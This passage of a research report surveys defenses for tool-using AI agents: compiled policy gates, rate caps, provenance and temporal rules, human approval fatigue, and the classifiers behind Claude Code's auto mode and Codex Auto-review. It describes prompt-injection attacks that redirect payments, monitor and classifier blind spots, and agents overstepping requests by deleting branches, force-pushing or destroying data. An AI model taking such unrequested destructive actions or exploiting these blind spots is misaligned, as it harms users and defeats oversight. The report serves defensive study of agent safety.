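so that it allows nothing the old policy refused. A solver, a program that decides logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Any change that would allow more calls needs approval, so an injected instruction can't quietly widen the agent's permissions. Only 6% of the changes in one test needed approval.

Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. In both tests, the system approved every request for wider permissions, to simulate a careless user. Hand-written rules brought the rate on Agent Security Bench to zero.

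These guarantees cover only what the rules express. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's security depends on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. It also notes that Progent does not address attacks on the text an agent produces.

### Rules compiled from a written policy

Many companies already have written policies, and a model can translate them into rules. In *NOMOS*, a program splits the policy into clauses. A model then matches each clause to a fixed list of conditions and tools. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that appear in at least three attempts. After compilation, the gate makes every decision without a model.

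The model's translations were not safe to use directly. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The resulting rule blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated, so no conversation could have continued. Simple automatic checks found this kind of error by comparing each rule with the tools' names and arguments. They repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer. When the developers switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

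On τ²-bench, the compiled gate reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke a clause in an independent set of hand-written rules from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. These figures depend partly on how one reads the customer confirmation rule. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the drop is from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the retailer.

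*NOMOS* also tests Progent's automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 46.5% to 5.6%, and the NOMOS gate reduced it to zero. Progent's remaining failures came from requests such as paying a bill "like last month", which don't name an account, so the policy it derived from the request could not restrict the recipient. This comparison comes from a competitor that also wrote the banking policy its own gate enforced.

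*NOMOS* compares its gate with a checker that has a model read the conversation before each change. Over 250 airline runs, the checker made 347 model calls and the gate made none. The average run took 37.1 seconds with the checker and 21.3 with the gate, whose decisions took about three microseconds each. Task success was similar, at 47.2% with the checker and 47.6% with the gate. When a local model did the checking, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on 16% of tasks, compared with 32% with the gate. Compiling the airline policy took 40 model calls, which cost nothing on the developers' own machines and $1.02 with a hosted model.

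VeriGuard adds more demanding checks before deployment. A model writes a policy as a Python function, along with formal conditions that it must satisfy. The system resolves ambiguities in the request, runs tests and then tries to prove

{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if the conditions C_pre hold when program p starts, the conditions C_post hold when it ends. If the proof fails, the model revises the code. The proof can't establish that the conditions capture what the operator meant, so a person still has to check them.

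VeriGuard stopped every attack in Agent Security Bench with four different models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks, compared with 42.1% when attacked without a defense. In a test that added VeriGuard's steps one by one, attack success reached zero before the proof was added, so the proof's contribution is unclear. VeriGuard also uses a model at run time to extract the function's arguments from the agent's data. If that model misidentifies a recipient, the proven code will check the wrong one.

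### How often rules block useful work

In tests without attacks, fixed rules increased agents' task success in some cases and reduced it in others. A common objection to such rules is that they are brittle and stop agents from doing legitimate work.

| Rules and tasks | Success without rules | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues' four gates, airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| NOMOS, airline | 39.2% | 47.6% |
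| NOMOS, retail | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| AgentSpec, safe household tasks | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| NOMOS, travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| NOMOS, banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| NOMOS, office work | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| NOMOS, Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |

In *NOMOS*, the losses in office work and Slack are clearly larger than chance would explain. The other differences, including the airline gain in a single attempt, could be due to chance, except that the gate clearly improved the agent's ability to complete the same task two, three or four times in a row.

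Rules improve task success when a forbidden action, such as a wrongful cancellation, would ruin the task, but reduce it when the agent has to act on something it found by reading. The *NOMOS* rules for Slack allow only targets that the user has named. If a user asks the agent to summarize an article that Bob posted, the agent has to open a link that the user never mentioned. The user hasn't named the link in an attacker's injected instruction either, so the rules block both calls.

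Loosening such a rule allows some attacks. The banking rule also accepts anyone in the account's transaction history, which lets the agent pay regular bills. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent sent an injected payment to someone in that history, and the gate allowed it. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks. In one of these, the agent paid $40,000 in four installments when the user had only asked a question. An operator therefore has to choose, for each tool, between blocking some legitimate calls and allowing some attacks. A strict rule makes more sense for payments than for opening links.

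Rules can also be wrong in ways that careful people miss. Under the airline's policy, passengers can't modify basic economy flights, but they can change cabin. The compiled rule and the hand-written rule in the independent set both refused either kind of change, so comparing the two sets could not reveal the error. The developers found it by checking individual refusals against the policy and the booking records.

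A fixed rule gives the same verdict whenever the call and the facts are the same, so an operator can find some mistakes by running a new rule over recorded calls before using it. In *NOMOS*, a telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Replaying old sessions showed that the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same condition on the tool that resumes a suspended phone line refused none of 44 calls, so the developers needed to remove the rule from only the payment-request tool.

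## Writing rules that count calls and remember earlier ones

To stop an agent from sending too many messages to approved people, a gate has to count the messages the agent has already sent. Other rules depend on a record of an earlier approval, or of where the agent found an account number.

### Caps on messages and deletions

A cap of 20 messages an hour would have slowed Chris Boyd's agent, but it still allows 480 messages in a day if nobody notices the problem, so the operator also needs a daily cap. A daily cap alone is not enough, because the agent could use it up in the first minute. For this reason, an example from Nylas, which sells email services to developers, combines a limit of 200 emails a day with a tighter hourly limit.

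If a gate resets its count on the hour, an agent limited to 20 messages an hour can send 20 at 9:59 and 20 more at 10:00. A rolling window, which counts the calls made in the 60 minutes before each new one, prevents this.

Microsoft's *Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for developers, describes another method, the token bucket. The bucket starts with C permits, each call uses one, and the bucket refills at r permits per second. In any period of t seconds, the agent can therefore make at most

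C + r × t

calls. In Microsoft's example, C is 3 and r is 1, which allows 3,603 calls in an hour. A setting like this protects a server from overload but does little to limit the total harm. The tutorial also covers a cap on the total number of calls, which the operator writes into the policy file. The policy program doesn't enforce that cap, so if the developer hasn't written code to count the calls, there is no limit.

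Both of Microsoft's methods count calls, and a single call can send a message to 500 people. A message cap should therefore count recipients:

```
check send_message(to, cc, bcc, text):
    n = number of addresses in to, cc and bcc
    if sent_last_hour + n > 20 or sent_last_24_hours + n > 60:
        reject "Message limit reached. Stop and tell the user."
    add n to both totals
    allow
```

If the agent has sent 15 copies in the past hour, this rule allows a message to five people but rejects a message to six. It counts every copy, including repeated messages to the same person. A rule that counted different recipients would have counted only two for the messages to Boyd and his wife.

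A cap on deletions should likewise count the deleted objects. This is harder when a call gives a search instead of a list, as one of the commands in Summer Yue's case did. The gate would then have to run the search itself, count the matches and allow the call to delete only those messages.

A cap on the number of calls can't prevent a single catastrophic deletion like the one at PocketOS, because a cap that refused the first call would ban the action entirely. Caps suit actions that do serious harm only when repeated many times.

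### Counters that miss part of the total

If five agents share a mail account but each has its own counter, a cap of 20 emails an hour becomes 100 an hour, or 2,400 a day. The same thing happens when an operator runs several copies of one agent. *Token Budgets* (2026), a paper on agents that overspend, notes that a limit kept inside one process does not extend to others, and suggests a shared quota service for large deployments. For email, the shared counter could belong to the mail account, since every agent has to send through it.

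Starting a new session can also reset a counter. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that depend on a session's history in AgentCore, the company's service for running agents. The calling program supplies the session ID, and each new ID starts with an empty history. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* therefore warns that a cap on calls per session is not a hard limit if the caller controls the ID. The harness should choose the ID, and the operator should keep any daily total outside the session. Editing the rules also resets the count, because AWS then ends every open session.

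A cap that looks correct can fail when calls run in parallel. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at once under a cap of $5,000. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero at each check and all $6,000 goes out. Adding up requests instead would block the third transfer.

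For the same reason, the message rule above adds to its totals before the message goes out. The disadvantage is that a message still uses up part of the allowance if it fails to send. The gate must also check and update the totals in one uninterrupted step, so that two calls can't both pass based on the same old total.

Counting requests doesn't work for some other rules. In AWS's system, for example, a rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the previous one has to look for completed transfers. The history already includes the request under review, so a rule that looked for recent requests would always find one and block every transfer.

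### What different rules need to know

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, sort rules into four classes according to the information they use.

| Class | What the rule uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-local | The current call | Refuse any payment above $5,000. |
| Relational | Data from earlier in the session | Pay only an account that appears in the user's past transactions. |
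| Metric | Earlier events and when they happened | Export a customer's data only if the customer consented in the last 24 hours. |
| Content-semantic | The meaning of a text | Refuse to send unsafe medical advice. |

An hourly cap is a metric rule, as is the study's rule against operating the same device a third time within six hours. A program can apply the first three classes of rules if it has the right records, but the content-semantic class needs a person or a model to judge the text. Kekatos and colleagues applied general rules about risky actions to R-Judge, a collection in which most of the harm is in what the agent writes. The rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, along with 16.3% of the safe ones.

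### An approval rule on a short log

Kekatos and colleagues write their rules in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. Their rule for destructive actions is

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The square means "always", ∀a means "for every a", the arrow means "only if", and the diamond means "at some earlier time". The whole formula means that the agent may take a destructive action only if an approval came first.

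The protection depends on what *a* stands for. Suppose a user approves emptying a mail folder called Newsletters. The table compares how three versions of the rule handle the calls that follow.

| Time | Agent's call | Any earlier approval is enough | The approval must name the folder | The approval must name the folder, be unused and be under an hour old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | Empty Newsletters | Allow | Allow | Allow |
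| 14:06 | Empty Clients | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| 09:00 the next day | Empty Newsletters again | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

The study's general rules use the loosest version, in which an approval covers everything later in the same recorded session. In one log, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes something. The rule accepts the deletion because it counts the agent's own call to that tool as an approval, although nothing in the log shows that a person agreed. The log comes from a collection that contains only attacks, so the rule missed an attack. In another log, the agent sends data out with no earlier approval, and the rule flags it.

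AWS's rules can express the strictest version. In one example, an agent may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came back within the past hour. Another example makes each approval good for one transfer, but it has two weaknesses that an operator should not copy. Its "approval" is an ordinary balance lookup, which the agent can make at any time. The rule also treats an approval as used only after a transfer completes, so two transfers sent at the same moment could both rely on the same approval.

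Rules that depend on earlier calls are also harder to analyze than single-call rules. AWS has tools that reason mathematically about policies in Cedar, its older rule language, but InfoQ reports that these tools don't work on conditions about history. The history also has to be reliable, with trusted timestamps and proof of where each event came from. AWS's rules can look back at most 24 hours, so a weekly cap needs a separate counter.

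### What happened when researchers replayed old attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules on recorded sessions. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. A program called MonPoly checked the logs against the rules, and no agent ran during the test.

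The logs came mainly from two collections. AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday tasks with planted instructions, covers banking, Slack, travel and office work. Its developers published about 36,700 recorded runs, with labels for whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished the user's task. STAC has 483 recorded attacks, each a chain of calls that look harmless one at a time and lead up to a harmful final step.

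| Recorded runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 71.8% (347 of 483) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 29.3% (36 of 123) |

The rules did worst in banking, where they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. A gate that refused every flagged call would make a banking agent impractical. In travel, the rules flagged only 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

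The rules flagged so many harmless runs because the logs contain almost no approvals. None of the AgentDojo runs includes one, because users write a single message at the start and cannot approve anything the agent proposes later. The rule that payments need an earlier approval therefore flagged every payment, legitimate or not. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy tells the agent to ask before changing a record, the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded sessions.

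The attack logs also have no timestamps, so they can't be used to test time limits. Kekatos and colleagues propose a log format that would supply the missing information. They could run their metric rules only on logs they wrote themselves, which shows that the rules work as intended but not how often they would catch a real problem.

The 29.3% figure is therefore weak evidence about an agent whose harness records approvals. If a user approved each legitimate payment, the rule would let those payments through, but the user would have to answer a question each time.

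A gate could have refused any recorded call that a rule flagged, but replaying the log can't show whether that would have prevented the attack, because the agent might have stopped or might have found another tool with the same effect. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule flagged something before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% a rule flagged that call itself, so a live gate could have acted in time in both groups. The rules flagged nothing in the remaining 29.9%.

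Other systems apply such rules while the agent is working. *MENTOR* (2026) blocks a call that comes too early and tells the agent which call must come first. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the rules while the model is still writing the call, so the finished call complies.

### Where an argument came from

Many harmful calls differ from ordinary ones only in provenance, the record of where a value came from. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking sessions in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless session, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in those transactions. In the attack, it goes to an account number that appears only in an email. Nothing in the payment call shows which session is the attack.

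A relational rule can use this difference by allowing payments only to accounts that appear in earlier account records.

| Rule for payments, tested on its own | Successful banking attacks flagged | Harmless banking runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any payment without an approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Flag any payment to an unknown account | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The harmless sample had only 25 runs. In a larger set of 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the provenance rule cleared 75 runs that the broader rule had flagged. The provenance rule still flags the first payment to a new plumber, so the user needs a way to confirm new payees. Like the banking rule in *NOMOS*, it allows a payment to the wrong person if that person is already in the records.

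A provenance rule works only if its record is accurate, and an attacker may be able to write to that record. In the tests, planted text could make the monitor trust an attacker's account in nearly all the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by making the monitor trust only values returned by lookups the agent had actually made. With this change, the rule caught at least as many attacks as before and flagged no more harmless runs. The change would not help if the attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

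The harness should therefore build the provenance record from its own log of calls and results, and keep it where the agent can't edit it. Kekatos and colleagues also suggest trusting only contacts that existed before the session began and tying each approval to an exact payee and amount.

AWS's documentation has a similar rule that allows a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. This stops the agent from sending money to an invented account number. But an agent that can look up any customer can make any customer's account eligible, so a transfer that meets the rule isn't necessarily one the user wanted.

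Tracking provenance could also have helped at PocketOS. The agent found an API token in a file and later used it in a curl command. A gate that had stored the file's contents could have matched the token and blocked the command. The gate would have missed the token if a script had read the file and sent the request without showing the token to the model.

### FORGE, ActGov and CaMeL

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, which records every message, call and result in a graph. A link between two events means that the earlier one may have influenced the later one. Before a call runs, FORGE follows the links backward and applies rules such as these:

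```
tainted(e) if e is untrusted input
tainted(e) if e depends on d, and tainted(d)
secret(e)  if e is sensitive data
secret(e)  if e depends on d, and secret(d)
deny(a)    if a sends data outside, and tainted(a), and secret(a)
```

Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document, then a confidential file, and then tries to email an outside address. The document taints the email and the file makes it secret, so FORGE blocks it. The agent could still send an outside email that depended on only one of the two.

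FORGE has no access to the model's internals, so it treats each reply as depending on everything in the context. Once the agent has read one untrusted page, all its later replies count as tainted. Palumbo and colleagues tested a strict policy that refuses important actions in that situation, and the agent completed only 33.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. With a more precise policy that checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from, the agent completed 62.5%.

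FORGE can also enforce approvals. In one test, a group of agents studying drug side effects needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database. They made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, and all 15 answers were correct either way. With FORGE, the average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4 and cost 7.1 cents instead of 5.9, mainly because the agents tried the query, were refused, got approval and tried again. FORGE's rule language has no built-in support for time, so operators who want an hourly cap have to manage the timestamps themselves.

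*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each call and its context to a short record. Each field has a fixed set of possible values and records, for example, whether an argument came from the user or from outside text, or whether an approval is still outstanding. Because the number of possible records is finite, a solver can search them before deployment for any that the rules would allow but a stated safety requirement forbids. At run time, a simple program applies the rules. As in VeriGuard, however, a language model supplies some of the facts, and the rules can't correct its mistakes.

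CaMeL (2025) restricts the agent earlier, by having it plan all the steps before carrying them out. Text that the agent reads along the way can supply a value for a step, but it isn't supposed to add a new step. CaMeL also limits where each piece of data may go. This gives strong protection against injected instructions, but it suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the agent can't plan the work until it has read the email.

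The table gives results on AgentDojo. The CaMeL figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who adapted CaMeL to their own test. They were promoting a competing system, so the figures may understate what CaMeL can do.

| System | Successful attacks, without and with it | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, precise policy | 14.1% and 0.9% | 83.7% and 62.5% |
| FORGE, strict policy | 14.1% and 0.6% | 83.7% and 33.2% |
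| ActGov, range over four models | 3.1–6.9% and 0% | 65.3–87.8% and 61.2–75.5% |
| CaMeL, range over the same models | 3.1–6.9% and 0–0.2% | 65.3–87.8% and 18.4–30.6% |

The FORGE rows can't be compared directly with the others because the two teams used different models and test cases. The FORGE tests also repeated the user's task after every batch of tool results, whether or not FORGE was on. All three systems nearly eliminated these attacks, so they differ more in how much useful work the agent could still do.

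FORGE's own decisions took a median of under a millisecond in a customer-service test. On AgentDojo, the average run still took 7.7 seconds with the precise policy, up from 5.9. ActGov's main burden is preparing the rules. For the results above, GPT-5.5 proposed rules over ten rounds, and people reviewed them.

That preparation doesn't carry over well to new kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues also used AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent has to follow some instructions from third parties. The agent, DeepSeek-v4-pro, completed 60.0% of the ordinary tasks with rules developed for AgentDyn, but only 10.0% with rules developed for AgentDojo. No attack succeeded with the AgentDojo rules, because they blocked almost everything. Progent, whose rules mainly check the current call, did slightly better than ActGov on AgentDojo with this model but completed only 21.7% of the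 AgentDyn tasks. CaMeL, again in the version that Zhang and colleagues adapted, completed none of them.

An operator who gives an agent new tools or a new kind of task should therefore expect to revise the rules that depend on earlier calls. AWS's service can log a new rule's decisions without enforcing them, so the operator can see which legitimate calls the rule would block before it interrupts any work.

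## Deciding unclear calls by human approval or by a classifier

Whether some calls are acceptable depends on what the user meant, which can't be determined by a fixed rule. The agent in Anthropic's log that was asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A rule that refuses every remote deletion would also refuse one the user had requested by name, and a rule that allows remote deletions would have let this one through.

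The effect of a command can be just as unclear. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally removes old build files and rebuilds the program. A file in the project, the Makefile, determines what `clean` deletes. In one of the paper's two example projects, `clean` deletes only the build folder, and in the other it deletes the source code and its entire history.

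Each unclear call needs its own judgment. The operator can ask a person to approve it or use a classifier, here a language model that reads the proposed call and part of the session and decides whether to allow it.

### How human approval wears off

Claude Code originally asked the user before running most commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

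A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most calls are harmless and even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. An experiment in the same August report provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

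Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains at least part of the drop, but testers who approved commands without reading them may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar decline among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Over 11,429 reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over that period. The rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, although better agents could explain part of it.

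Many approval prompts also give the user too little information to judge the call. In 31 of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In another 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

People do better when approval prompts are short and in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, divided 113 people from outside the software industry into three groups, each using a different kind of approval. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks.

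| Who decided | Share of the seven unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 53.9% |
| The participant's own standing rules: allow, ask or never | about 40% |

The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. In the third group, 81% of the rules participants wrote were "ask", so most decisions still came back to them. A participant might have welcomed some of the milder actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. But more than a third of the participants who decided on every action approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet.

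Outside experiments, many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that about half of active terminal users had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of colleagues at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One had pre-approved a command that starts a second copy of the agent with its checks off.

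*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. A "don't ask again" button can turn a tired user's click into a permanent permission.

Asking for approval more often can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a mathematical model in which each question uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The testers' results fit the model, though it is not itself a study of real reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that operators check whether reviewers still notice problems by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. It also recommends rotating people between tasks and not assigning approval to anyone who benefits when the agent's work goes through.

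### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to both constant prompts and no checks at all. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor now start in it by default. Each proposed call goes through these steps:

1. The harness applies the operator's fixed rules. A "deny" rule blocks the call and an "ask" rule prompts the user, and the classifier can't overrule either.
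2. It allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also follows the user's own "allow" rules, except for very broad ones such as a rule approving every Python command.
3. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later through version control.
4. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere. In the first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
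5. If the first stage flags the call, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
6. If the verdict is still to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block.
7. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. In a run with no user present, it ends the process.

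Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes the four levels of written rules that the classifier follows. Hard denials come first, and nothing the user says in the conversation can override them. By default, they cover sending code or secrets to outsiders. Soft denials cover other destructive actions, such as production deployments. The operator can write exceptions to soft denials, and a user can override a soft denial by specifically requesting the action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

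By this standard, "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize deletions on the server, so the classifier should block the command. The agent could then delete only the local copies or ask what the user meant. If the user replied by naming three branches to delete on the server too, the classifier should allow the same command for those branches.

A hard denial still depends on a model recognizing that the rule applies, so an operator who wants a tool or command blocked every time should use a fixed "deny" rule.

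### What the classifier is not shown

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It leaves out the results because an attacker might have planted instructions in a web page or file the agent reads.

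In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when its input included the explanations and results. Leaving out the explanations, the results and the user's messages gave the lowest false-negative rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Leaving out the tool results also hides useful evidence from the classifier. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the identifier in a lookup or made it up. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts separately. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now sees which files have uncommitted changes, and before an upload it checks whether the destination is public.

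Sub-agents need a further check because they receive their instructions from the main agent instead of the user, so a task the user never requested would look authorized. The classifier reviews the task before the main agent hands it over, while the user's messages are still available, and reviews the sub-agent's actions after it finishes.

### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic published results for the first stage alone and for both stages together, based on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

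| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an operator worried about overeager agents, but it comes from only about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

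Take again an agent that makes 10,000 calls, ten of them dangerous. At these rates, the expected numbers are

harmless calls blocked = 0.004 × 9,990 ≈ 40

dangerous calls missed = 0.17 × 10 = 1.7

The classifier would block about 48 calls, and roughly 40 of them would be harmless. That is tolerable because the agent usually only has to try again after a false block. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless calls and miss 0.7 dangerous ones, so the second stage prevents some 800 needless blocks but lets through about one more dangerous call. Even if the average error rate is low, that one call could do serious damage, such as deleting a production database.

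In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. It might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission to force-push, or treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

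The error rate is much higher when every request is ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on 128 requests for server and deployment work in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the scope or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check. Of the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

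Misses were most common in cleanup tasks, at 92.9%. When the usual command-line program was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were so different. Anthropic has also changed auto mode since then. An operator whose users give vague instructions should still expect a miss rate above 17%.

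### Harm that the command does not reveal

A classifier that reads only the request and the command can't judge code it hasn't seen. Anthropic instructs its classifier to evaluate any script the agent wrote earlier in the session, which it can do because the script's text is in the agent's tool calls. If a script was already in the project, the classifier sees only its file name, even if the agent has read the file.

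Wu and colleagues tested this in October with 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode and in 71.6% with no approval system. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%. The agent and the classifier both ran on other companies' models, so these results reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic ships. The runs without approval also used a different harness.

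Their own system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to keep the result. It saves a copy of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the agent continues from the new state. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

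In one task, a user asked the agent to update a database with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so Caper's model blocked the change. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update.

When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code, using the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the broader set. The report also reduced needless blocks. Each of the 102 tasks had a harmless version with the same request and command. In Wu and colleagues' own harness, the approving model blocked 61.8% of these harmless versions without the report and 1.0% with it.

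Caper can undo changes only inside the container. It could not have restored a volume on Railway's servers, and with the network off it would have recorded only that the command tried to connect. A malicious tool could detect the trial run and delay its harmful actions until later. Caper is therefore best suited to local builds and scripts.

### Auto mode against human reviewers

Anthropic also ran auto mode on the commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It blocked 937 of the commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, and 110 got past both.

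The difference is too large to be chance, but the result comes from the company that makes auto mode, and the test conditions were unusual. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not harm anything they cared about. They might have looked more carefully in their own projects, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the test measured attention more than judgment about what a user had meant. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for this test.

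In a second comparison, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

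Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they did. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode sessions, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented no harm. These results support the tester study but would be weak evidence on their own.

The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

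Over both sets of attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined result includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks. Neither result is an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find auto mode's weaknesses.

### Codex Auto-review and the prompt injection test

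OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar system that reviews far fewer calls. The agent works in a sandbox with limited file access and, by default, no network. It can act freely inside these limits and must request approval to go beyond them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that answers these requests in place of the user.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
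| Reviews | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and outside tools that require approval |
| Does not review | Read-only tools and edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox already allows |
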